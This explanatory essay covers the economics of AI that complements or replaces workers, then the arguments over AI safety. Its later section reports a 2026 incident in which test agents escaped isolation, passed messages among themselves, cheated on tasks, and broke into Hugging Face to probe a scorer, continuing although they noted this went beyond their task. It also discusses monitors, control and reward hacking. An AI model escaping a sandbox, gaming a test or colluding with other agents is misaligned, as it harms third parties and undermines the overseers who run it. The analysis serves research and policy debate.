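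Several things could prevent the shortage. Experts would earn more as they became scarce, which would encourage firms and young people to invest in training again, though this would take years. AI could also shorten the training or let people in by another route. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often to IT support or office work, where employers do not require formal qualifications. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', though people who change jobs often get a rise anyway. The shortage would matter much less if AI could do the experts' work by then, but it would then probably no longer complement senior staff.

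## 2025 and 2026: whether AI can be steered towards supporting workers

A firm that gives beginners' simple tasks to AI could often use the same software to train those beginners faster. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (February 2026), the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argued that companies neglect such uses and that governments should encourage them. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skill and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. This test is demanding because a tool can let people do more and still lower the price of their skill.

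They argue that expertise is worth money only if somebody needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn a guard's job in three days, while a controller needs years of study and thousands of hours of supervised practice.

### Five types of technology

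Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five types, mostly with examples from an electrician's work:

| Type | Example | Output per hour | Value of expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers get better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up | Up or down | About the same |
| Capital-augmenting: a machine gets better at what it already does | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up | Up or down | About the same |
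| Automating: a machine takes over workers' tasks | A robot that installs cables | Up | Down | Down |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers can do experts' tasks | A fingertip sensor that replaces a blood test | Up | Up for newcomers, often down for experts | Up or down |
| New task-creating: people need skills that nobody needed before | Fibre-optic networks | Up | Up | Up |

All five raise output per hour, so you can't tell from productivity figures which type a company has bought. A better tool can also hurt the electricians who use it. Suppose the electric stripper lets an electrician wire 25% more sockets a day. If competition pushes the price per socket down 30%, the day's takings fall by 12.5% (1.25 × 0.70 = 0.875).

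New tasks avoid this problem because they create demand for skills that few workers offer yet. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues count only technology that creates new tasks as unambiguously good for workers. For example, US statistics did not list data scientists as an occupation until 2018. By 2024 the country had 246,000, with median pay of $113,000.

Even here they add two caveats. First, the new work has to be hard to learn. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most were low-paid jobs in warehouses and delivery. Second, the people who lose old tasks may not be qualified for the new ones. Since 1980 automation has mostly displaced factory and clerical workers, while much of the new work has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs that often require a degree. New tasks are therefore good for workers as a group but may do little for a displaced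 worker such as a 50-year-old machinist.

### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

To show how much design matters, Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. They need vocational training and a federal certificate, or a certified colleague to supervise them.

The *Aviation Maintenance Automator* uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide the wearer through every inspection and repair. Anyone who can handle basic tools and follow directions can service a plane with it, so airlines no longer need to pay for expertise. Mechanics' pay falls even if cheaper maintenance leads airlines to hire more of them.

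The *AMT Assistant* works with aviation maintenance technicians (AMTs) who already know the job. A mechanic sends it photographs, notes and diagnostic data, and it suggests tests and repairs and fills in the paperwork. Mechanics can then deal with rare faults that they couldn't handle before. The tool also generates practice cases, like a flight simulator, so that juniors become experts sooner, which gives experienced mechanics more competition. The Assistant therefore both creates new tasks and levels expertise.

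*AMT Liftoff* teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Demand for that work is growing and very few people do it yet, so the trainees don't undercut existing workers. This is the only tool the economists call unequivocally pro-worker, and they accept that such cases are probably rare. They also foresee the first spacecraft mechanics complaining when a later version makes it easier for others to enter the field.

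Liftoff's good result depends as much on growth in the space industry as on the software's design. If the number of launches stopped growing, the same software would train people for jobs that did not exist. The Assistant's effect on pay similarly depends on how much more maintenance airlines want once maintenance gets cheaper. A developer who understands exactly what a tool does may therefore still not know which of the five types it will be.

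The best evidence about an existing tool comes from food delivery in China. Couriers have to phone customers to get into locked buildings. Couriers with impaired hearing completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews than others with similar experience. In 2024 one platform added a chatbot that converts between speech and text. The gap in reviews closed, and the hearing-impaired couriers began to outperform the others. The chatbot took over a small task that had kept these couriers from using their skills.

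Another pair of tools suggests that whether AI supports workers depends little on the technology itself. Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant for cleaners, explains how to remove a stubborn stain and checks by camera that the job is finished. Amazon's Flex app hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two are technically similar but intended for different purposes. They can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' assistant for surveillance too.

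### Whether automation has to be nearly flawless

If AI can advise an expert, it might also replace the expert. Acemoglu and colleagues expect this to happen less often than many people think, because automation has to be nearly flawless and a collaborator does not. Nobody would keep a spreadsheet that invented figures, but a stethoscope is useful to a doctor without being anywhere close to infallible. (They also mention an AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish.)

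This contrast is too sharp. An automatic system needs to be good enough that paying somebody to check it costs more than the mistakes it makes. Suppose a check costs $50 and catches every mistake. It is worth the money if

chance of a mistake × cost of a mistake > $50

| Cost of a mistake | Checking pays if AI is wrong more often than |
|---|---|
| $100 | 1 time in 2 |
| $10,000 | 1 time in 200 |
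| $1,000,000 | 1 time in 20,000 |

An AI that is wrong a third of the time could work alone on the cheapest of these jobs, but the economists' "near-flawless" is about the right standard for one working alone on an aircraft engine. As with the freelance projects, an AI that fails more than half the time can still save its users money.

As AI becomes more reliable, it reaches these thresholds one after another, starting with the tasks where mistakes matter least. People probably also get worse at checking its work. A mechanic who finds an error in one diagnosis out of ten has a reason to stay alert, but will struggle to do so when the rate falls to one in five thousand.

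The argument from flawlessness thus explains well why AI needed experts in early 2026, but it gives little reason to expect that AI always will. Acemoglu and colleagues partly accept this when they call the core tasks of teachers, health workers and craftspeople unsuited to full automation "at least at present". The argument will hold longest where mistakes have very serious consequences or where the law requires a person to take responsibility.

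### Why companies might not build such tools

Acemoglu and colleagues have the impression that most AI investment goes to automation, though they admit that nobody has authoritative figures. This is surprising if pro-worker tools make staff more productive, because companies should then want such tools without any encouragement. Acemoglu and colleagues blame misaligned incentives among both the companies that buy AI and those that sell it.

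Companies that buy automation may do so to pay workers less, even if this makes production less efficient. Suppose a factory pays a technician $80,000 because its best-selling product depends on what the technician knows. The technician's next-best job would pay $60,000, and a machine that does the same work costs $70,000. The factory gains $10,000 by buying the machine. But the machine takes $70,000 of resources and frees a worker who will produce only about $60,000 elsewhere, so the economy is about $10,000 worse off. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that firms aim automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

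On the sellers' side, the leading AI companies have learned to build and market automation software, and start-ups design products that those companies or their customers will buy. The economists also think the AI field is dominated by an ideology that treats AGI as its highest goal. Workers may add to the problem if they don't want to learn tools that require new skills.

Acemoglu and colleagues list nine policies:

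- Use public spending on health care and education to create demand for pro-worker tools.
- Build up AI expertise in government.
- Direct research grants towards AI that works well with people.
- Award prizes to competing developers.
- Tax labour and machines more equally.
- Enforce competition law against dominant AI companies.
- Give workers a say in how employers use AI.
- Give people legal rights over AI training that uses their work.
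- Loosen licensing rules, so that a nurse with good tools may do some of a doctor's tasks.

The policy on health care and education is the most practical, because governments pay for much of both. In the United States, public insurance covers 43% of health spending, which totalled $4.9 trillion in 2023, and public money covers 92% of spending on schools. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, could set its rates to reward hospitals that equip nurse practitioners with AI. After a 2009 law introduced payments and penalties to promote electronic health records, the share of US hospitals with them rose from about 10% to nearly all in less than a decade. This shows that governments can get a technology adopted, but not that they can pick one that makes people's skills more valuable.

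### Gans's objections

Joshua Gans, one of the three economists who answered Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" with the example of London taxi drivers, wrote that the paper annoyed him. He sees a paradox in its definition of a pro-worker tool, which is supposed to give workers more expertise and also make expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so if a tool spreads it, the price should fall.

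Gans points out that education also levels expertise. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and then schools taught everybody. No one concludes that universal schooling was bad for workers. He thinks economists who teach for a living should be slow to classify technology that levels expertise as being of doubtful benefit to workers.

Whether workers gain overall from a levelling tool depends on how much demand for their work rises when it gets cheaper. Suppose 100 mechanics earn $80,000 each, and a training tool lets 50 people who earned $30,000 each become mechanics too. In one case, each 1% fall in mechanics' pay leads employers to use about 2% more maintenance, while in the other they use only about 0.5% more.

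| Employers' response to a 1% fall in pay | New pay | Loss to the 100 mechanics | Gain to the 50 newcomers | All 150 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% more work | $65,300 | $1.47 million | $1.77 million | +$0.30 million |
| 0.5% more work | $35,600 | $4.44 million | $0.28 million | −$4.17 million |

Neither row counts what passengers gain from cheaper flights. Gans accepts that the total income going to workers can fall in this way, and compares this to monopoly. A monopolised industry makes higher profits than a competitive one, but few people would defend a monopoly for that reason.

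The paradox applies to levelling tools, but it does not make the definition contradictory. Expertise can become more common and more expensive at once if demand grows faster than supply, as with data scientists. Acemoglu and colleagues already concede much of this, including that expertise must be scarce to pay well, that levelling creates losers, and that their Assistant could hurt experienced mechanics. They refuse to call ride-hailing pro-worker, but they acknowledge that the new drivers evidently preferred it to their alternatives. The two sides agree on what happened to taxi drivers but disagree about whether to call it good for workers.

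Gans's argument about prediction is stronger. One of the paper's examples is software that suggests how a teacher might regroup a class by what each pupil finds difficult. It might make good teachers more valuable, or it might let less skilled people teach well enough to replace them. The paper says only that schools "might ultimately want to hire more teachers". The tool was unfinished when the economists wrote about it, so it's hard to see how they could have been more definite.

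Gans also objects that the nine policies have no clear connection to a market failure. Governments tax fossil fuels because their price leaves out the damage from pollution, and he wants an equally specific reason for steering AI. The example of the factory that buys an inefficient machine to save on wages seems to provide one, and he gives it too little weight. More equal taxes on labour and machines would make that purchase less attractive, and competition law addresses the power of dominant sellers. But the merits of several other policies, such as hiring AI experts into government, don't depend on whether the market favours automation. Looser licensing even conflicts with the paper's own definition, since it exposes doctors to more competition. It may still be a good policy, because patients and nurses would gain.

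### When a firm stops short of full automation

Companies may keep people involved even without any policy, because the last few percent of accuracy are so expensive. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) works out when this happens for computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image.

They measure the work that AI saves by how far it narrows down the possibilities. Suppose a biologist has to decide which of eight equally likely species appears in a photograph. Three yes-or-no questions are enough, since each can halve the list. If AI cuts the list to two species, one question remains, and the AI has done two-thirds of the work. The general formula is

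share of work replaced = (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the AI leaves) / (uncertainty at the start − uncertainty the job allows)

with a maximum of 100%. The firm then chooses the level of accuracy at which the cost of the AI plus the pay for the remaining work is lowest.

Li and colleagues trained image-recognition models with different amounts of data, training and computing to find out how much of each accuracy requires. For a simple task with two possible answers, such as whether a part has a defect, their smaller setup replaces 80.4% of the work. A setup with four times the data, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times as large replaces 91.1%.

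Suppose a factory spends $100,000 a year on this inspection. The smaller model would save the factory $80,400 a year. The larger one would save another $10,700, but training it takes about 100 times as much computing (5 × 20). If the upgrade costs more than $10,700 a year, the factory will keep the smaller model and pay a person to handle the cases that model can't.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. But this depends heavily on how many firms share a system. If 1,000 factories share a larger model, they save another $10.7 million a year in total, which could easily pay for the upgrade.

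The table shows how much this matters in the United States. It gives their estimates of the share of pay for visual tasks that firms could save by automating, when they choose whatever is cheapest.

| Who shares an AI system | Through full automation | Through partial automation | Not automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside the firm | 2.4% | 8.4% | 89.2% |
| The whole economy | 95.8% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

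Li and colleagues treat the second row as an upper limit, since a camera system built for one factory may not suit another. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already sell the same language models to everybody, and those models can increasingly handle new tasks without special training. Such models are normally shared, so the cost of the last few percent protects workers much less.

Complex work is somewhat better protected from automation. If firms in an industry shared systems, computer vision could take over about 24% of airport security screeners' working time. Almost all of this would be full automation, because screeners choose between a few categories. Zoologists, by contrast, have to tell some 250 species apart. Visual tasks take up 13% of their time, and AI could economically replace only about 6%, all through partial automation. The model leaves out new tasks and changes in wages,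 so it can't show what the screeners would do next.

### If AI could do every task

Acemoglu and colleagues think AGI is distant and warn that expecting it can become an excuse for not investing in people. The warning is reasonable, but it leaves open whether AI could still complement people if it could do everything they do.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to perform them. As computing improves, machines can do more complex tasks. If the complexity of human work has no upper limit, and enough very hard tasks remain, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, perhaps because the brain has limited computing power, machines will eventually reach it and wages will collapse.

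New tasks may not prevent this. Korinek and Suh break work into very small pieces, and at that level a new job mostly recombines old abilities. "Prompt engineering", for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging whether to try again. A machine that can already do all of these can do the new job as soon as it exists. Technology that creates new tasks would then no longer raise the labour share, though it is the only type that the MIT economists call unambiguously pro-worker.

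Wages can also collapse before machines can do everything. Take a simple version of the model with L workers and K machines, in which a machine is as good as a worker at any task it can do. Production needs all tasks, and they are hard to substitute for one another (the elasticity is 0.5). If machines can do a share m of the tasks, then

output Y = 1 / (m²/K + (1 − m)²/L)

wage = Y² × (1 − m)² / L²

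These formulas hold until m reaches K/(K + L). Beyond that point there are more tasks for machines than the machines can cover, so people work alongside them on the same tasks. Output is then K + L, and a worker earns the same as a machine, which is 1. For one worker:

| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 98% |
| 50% | 3 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 75% |
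| 75% | 3 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 75% | 9 | 8.00 | 4.00 | 50% |
| 100% | 9 | 10.00 | 1.00 | 10% |

Automation raises the wage at first, because the worker can concentrate on the tasks that only a person can do. When 75% of tasks are automated, there are too few machines for those tasks, and human work is no longer scarce. Adding six more machines makes the remaining human tasks the bottleneck and quadruples the wage. But once machines can do every task, extra machines no longer help the worker.

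Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of machines, and they simulate four outcomes. In the "business as usual" scenario, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and wages keep rising. In two AGI scenarios, one lasting 20 years and the other five, machines become able to do every task by the end, and wages collapse before then. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the results, the economy in the 20-year scenario eventually grows by 18% a year. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones, so wages collapse and later recover, as they do in the table when the number of machines rises from three to nine.

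In the AGI scenarios, slower automation would help workers, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its output. Brynjolfsson's argument leads to the same choice if machines can do the inventing.

### Wages tied to the price of computing

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), who developed the task model with Acemoglu, studies the very long run. He assumes that AI can do any work with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing without limit. In *Discussion*, their published comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise this economic definition of AGI because it allows a rigorous argument about the consequences.

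Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing energy, growing food or advancing science, is essential to growth. The economy can keep growing without more *supplementary* work, which might include crafts, hospitality, live performance and, he thinks, academic economics.

In his model, AI eventually does all kinds of bottleneck work. If only people could produce energy, for example, its supply would stay limited while everything else grew. The price of energy would rise until using computing to produce it became worthwhile, however much computing that required. People may still do bottleneck work alongside AI, and may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

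Wages then depend on what it costs to replace a person with computing. If an AI needs $30 of computing to do what an accountant does in an hour, no employer will pay the accountant more than $30 an hour. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than it would cost to automate, since otherwise somebody would automate it. These wages can stay well above zero, because computing that replaces an accountant can't do anything else at the same time.

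The labour share nevertheless tends to zero. Suppose all human work together always earns 100. When computing also earns 100, workers receive half of all income. When computing earns 1,000, they receive 9%, and when it earns 10,000, they receive 1%.

By Restrepo's figures, the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and a human brain performs at least 10¹⁶. Eight billion brains therefore have about 80,000 times as much capacity as all the computers. If computing doubled every year, it would need about 16 years to match the brains. It could overtake people in economic terms much sooner if AI needs fewer operations than a brain for the same work, as a calculator does for arithmetic.

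Restrepo also proves that total wages can't end up lower than they were before AGI. He supposes that some workers move to a zone without AGI, where they produce what they used to. If they could earn more there than outside, the economy would not have been using them efficiently. He concedes that the proof fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other scarce resources, such as land, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of those too.

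Restrepo's result sounds much more cheerful than the collapse that Korinek and Suh describe because it uses a different starting point. He compares wages with those in an economy that has no computing. In the table above, a worker without machines would produce 1, and the wage after full automation is also 1, so his result holds even though the wage has dropped from 4. Workers today already use many machines, so their wages could fall from current levels without contradicting his result.

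It does not protect individuals either. If automation is limited by the supply of computing, it happens gradually and people have time to move between tasks. But if it is limited by what AI knows how to do, a single breakthrough can automate the last task that made a skill scarce, and pay for that skill drops at once. Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, suggests paying everyone a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. If his model is right, who owns the computers will eventually affect most people's incomes far more than whether developers designed AI to help workers.

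### Work that customers want a person to do

Customers may insist on a human even where a machine could do the work. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests and judges as examples. If there are enough of these jobs, wages keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible.

Restrepo doubts that people will insist on a human for long. He asks whether an anxious patient would still choose a human therapist over an AI that matched the best therapists in the world, knew the patient perfectly and never got tired. He assumes that, for customers, enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch, and his result for workers' share of income depends on that assumption. If people always spent 20% of their income on services that only a person could supply, and those services needed nothing but labour, workers' share could never fall below 20%.

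Some evidence suggests that the preference is strong. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* points out that bars in almost every American town still pay live bands, even bad ones, although recordings of much better musicians are available. Pianists still have work a century after the invention of the self-playing piano.

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, develops this into a forecast. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. As Fortune (2026) summarises his argument, people kept eating but spent less of their time making food, and moved into factories and then services. Imas expects AI to make standard goods cheap in the same way, leaving people with more to spend on teaching, care, hospitality and crafts, where the person is part of what the customer pays for. He calls this the relational sector. AI would then complement the work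 of a childminder who never uses it, because parents would be richer and could spend more on childcare.

Imas and Graelin Mandel ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, but a print made with AI only 21% more. This is good evidence that AI makes art feel less exclusive. It provides little evidence about nursing or teaching, which patients and parents mostly buy for the results. The forecast also depends on ordinary people sharing in the new wealth. Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, and says that his argument works best for rich countries and may be worrying for poorer ones that rely on making standard goods.

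Philip Trammell, whose essay on this subject Imas discusses, replied in a comment that technology also gives people new things to buy. The rich have always spent more than the poor on human performers, and we are now hundreds of times richer than people in the Dark Ages. Yet almost none of our spending goes to performers, presumably because inventors kept coming up with other attractive things. What billionaires buy today is therefore a poor guide to what everybody will buy when they are that rich.

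Trammell's objection is serious for any claim about the labour share, because AI that can do research should produce new goods faster than ever. It is less damaging to the narrower claim that many people will still have paid work. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans working in education, care, hospitality and similar services. To replace them, an AI would have to match their skills and be accepted by their customers.

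## 2025 and 2026: whether the framing makes AI safer

Some people recommend complementary AI because they expect it to be safer, rather than for its effect on pay. They give two contradictory arguments. One group holds that AI is only a tool, so people who fear "rogue" systems are worrying about the wrong thing. The other holds that AI is becoming an agent, and that developers should keep it a tool while they can.

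### The view that AI is only a tool

In the article that Microsoft published, Archer and Wiltsche argue from their account of what AI is that its most immediate risks do not come from human-like intentions. A model can state falsehoods convincingly, automate flawed decisions on a large scale, or do damage because nobody limited what it could access. They therefore look for safety in the checks and limits around the model, which engineers call a "harness". They hold the system's builders responsible and argue that builders can't hand that responsibility to the model or share it with the model.

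Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft prescriptions. Ordinary software rejects any dose above a fixed limit, a pharmacist approves the rest, and the hospital keeps a record of each step. If the model proposes ten times the right dose, the limit protects the patient whether the model misread a decimal point or "wanted" to do harm.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion without the philosophy. They count technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". They reject the idea that AI is like a separate species, and argue that people can keep control of it without a technical breakthrough. Engineers already know how to give a program only the access it needs, watch what it does and shut it down when something looks wrong. Narayanan and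 Kapoor also expect companies to test a system on small jobs before trusting it with big ones, so a system that badly misread its instructions would fail early, when it could do little harm.

The hospital's safeguards are worth having whatever AI turns out to be. But their existence doesn't show that the fear of rogue systems is misplaced. That conclusion also assumes that companies will use such safeguards and that the safeguards will work.

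### Two proposals for keeping AI a tool

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks that the danger comes from training AI to pursue goals in the world. Like Bostrom, he fears that such a system would acquire resources and resist being switched off. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" instead, which would explain the world and answer questions about it without trying to change anything. It has two parts:

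- A *world model* proposes theories that could explain the available data and gives each one a probability.
- An *inference machine* uses all of these theories to answer questions, such as how likely a new drug is to damage the liver.

The design resembles the advisory tool that Karnofsky described in 2012, but it puts much more weight on reporting uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues would also use it to guard against harm from other AI systems. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if that chance was too high.

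Suppose an agent wants to delete some old files to free up space, and two theories fit what the Scientist AI knows. The files are probably spare copies (90%), in which case deleting them has a 0.1% chance of doing serious harm. But they may be a clinic's only patient records (10%), in which case the chance is 80%. The overall chance is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 80% = 8.1%

With a limit of 1%, the Scientist AI would block the deletion, whereas a program that relied only on the most likely theory would allow it.

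The design has considerable drawbacks. Weighing every theory that fits the data takes far more computing than anybody has, so developers would have to approximate, and the approximation might fail in the unusual cases that matter most. A guard also blocks some harmless actions. If it stops one harmless action in 200, an agent that needs 500 actions for a job has only an 8% chance of finishing uninterrupted (0.995⁵⁰⁰). Somebody could still turn the adviser into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it for the best next step and carries out the answer.

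Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, would therefore use the law to limit what developers can build. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes AI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts protein shapes is very good at one task, a driverless car acts by itself but can only drive, and a chatbot can discuss almost any subject but acts only when instructed. Aguirre considers such systems manageable, but he wants to stop developers from building systems that are strong in all three respects, which is roughly what AI companies mean by AGI.

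He proposes that governments track large amounts of computing power and cap what developers may use, with a limit of 10²⁷ operations for training a model. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm, so a victim would not have to prove carelessness. Riskier systems would need stronger evidence of safety before anyone could use them.

These limits would rule out much of what customers want to buy, because an agent's autonomy saves them work. The United States and China would probably each have to agree to the cap and check that the other kept to it. The cap would also weaken over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, after three years developers could stay within the cap and reach abilities that today would take eight times the computing it allows.

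Aguirre published his proposal in March 2025, when agents still failed at most long tasks. A government that adopted it now would probably have to restrict products that people already use every day, which is politically much harder than banning products that do not exist yet.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet. Many of them got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

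OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of these joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that came up in the agents' messages during the incident.

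The agents had quickly found a way to get the right answers by cheating. From a published description of the test, they concluded that an automatic scorer would notice the cheating and fail them. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn more about this scorer. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97 showed an interest in the scorer. But OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its answer, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

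Nothing in this account requires hatred of people or a wish to survive. The agents were trying to pass a test that people had set. The details nevertheless support both views of AI, in different places:

| Finding | View it supports |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards and missed early warnings | AI is only a tool, and its builders could have prevented the harm |
| The agents mostly sought a passing score | Both: they had no human-like grudge, and did serious harm without one |
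| About 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered | AI is becoming an agent, because a tool does not pick new targets |
| Agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, and continued | AI is becoming an agent, and instructions alone do not restrain it |
| Some agents dropped their own tasks to work for the group | AI is becoming an agent, and its purpose may stop coming from a person |
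| The agents left plenty of traces and rarely tried to deceive people | AI is only a tool, at least for now |

The finding about dropped tasks complicates the claim that AI is execution-oriented. People set the original purpose, but some agents took up goals from other agents, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. OpenAI thinks this cooperation came from training agents to work together on shared tasks. It also found that cheating had become more common during one training run and that the training had then rewarded it. So people caused the behaviour, apparently without intending to.

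METR's evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators had six days to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not study how good OpenAI's safeguards were or how the behaviour arose in training.

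### Who is to blame, and whether that settles the danger

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents but missed the warning signs and failed to act. In late May, one of its teams noticed the agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how important this was.

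In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it treats the agents' independence as the cause of the break-in and draws attention away from OpenAI, the company that created the conditions for it. Singh and Samir Passi call the freedom to choose how to carry out a task "delegated discretion." OpenAI had trained its agents to persist and then given them a great deal of this discretion.

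Singh is right about responsibility, but who is responsible does not determine how dangerous the agents are. If a dog bites a postman, the owner has to pay, but the postman still has good reason to fear the dog. People can fully blame OpenAI and also conclude that its agents did something a tool does not do.

The argument about language is confused in a similar way. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote a popular account of the incident, describing "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell inside OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth both objected to it. Seth accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies need much better testing and isolation, but he criticized the wording. "Civilization" does suggest far more than the transcripts contain, but Hugging Face would have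 had the same problem however the incident was described.

Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, goes further and argues that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself. A rogue AI would have to be general enough to overpower everybody, yet unable to notice when a command has become absurd. A truly general intelligence would stop and question the command. In Archer's view, language models are "plot extenders" that continue whatever story they are given, so the break-in shows the limits of their generality.

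That may be a fair point about the word "general", but it offers little comfort. Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning applied to any machine that was fast and followed the wrong purpose. If 700 agents break into a company because they are extending a plot, the company has still been broken into. The transcripts also don't fit Archer's account very neatly. One agent refused to join because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data. Archer could answer that these agents were extending a different plot, but then it's hard to see what evidence could count against the theory.

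Kapoor and Narayanan changed their position more openly. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, paid too little attention to harm during development and testing, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tasks such as hacking. They still think known methods would have prevented the break-in, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

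Kapoor and Narayanan now put most weight on *control*, which limits the damage an AI can do even if its aims are wrong, and less on *alignment*, which tries to give it the right aims. They accept that control is an unsolved problem for increasingly capable agents, which departs from the claim that control needs no breakthrough. They are cautiously optimistic that enough investment will let control keep up.

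The more agents try to break out, the more likely it is that one succeeds, but also that someone notices. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts and 700 agents each try once, independently, the chance of stopping all of them is less than 1 in 1,000. But there would also be hundreds of blocked attempts, each of which can raise an alarm. This helps only if the company investigates the alarm and stops the agents, which OpenAI failed to do in time. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want standards for how AI companies organise themselves, as well as better software.

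They are also somewhat reassured that the problem came to light while agents were still bad at hiding what they had done and far from causing a catastrophe. The incident supports this, but it can't show that the next problem will be as easy to spot.

Most people in this argument accept the same facts about July and disagree about what caused them and what will happen next. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, found a similar pattern when they used language models to break down arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On whether AI threatens human existence, optimists and pessimists seldom disagreed about the present. Their differences lay mainly in forecasts and beliefs about causes. (The guests on one podcast are hardly a representative sample, and the analysis does not judge who is right.)

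### Whether a person in the loop protects anyone

Nobody approved the agents' individual steps in July, so the break-in is not evidence against human supervision. But supervision protects people only if the supervisor can still do the work and is willing to disagree with the machine.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined the first of these conditions in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in August 2025. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4%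 afterwards.

If AI caused that drop, regular use had quickly made doctors about a fifth worse at finding adenomas without it. But the study did not assign doctors or patients at random. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the clinics had also become much busier. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so tired or hurried doctors might explain some of the decline. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than before. Loss of skill may have affected those examinations too, but AI usually raises detection in randomised trials, so perhaps the patients or the working conditions had changed. The study gives good reason to run a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

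*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer evidence, from a randomised experiment, that assistance can interfere with learning. The study involved nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school pupils, some of whom used GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with an ordinary chat version did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse in a later exam where nobody could use it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm in the exam. The tool's design mattered a great deal, though pupils learning a skill for the first time are quite different from doctors who already have it.

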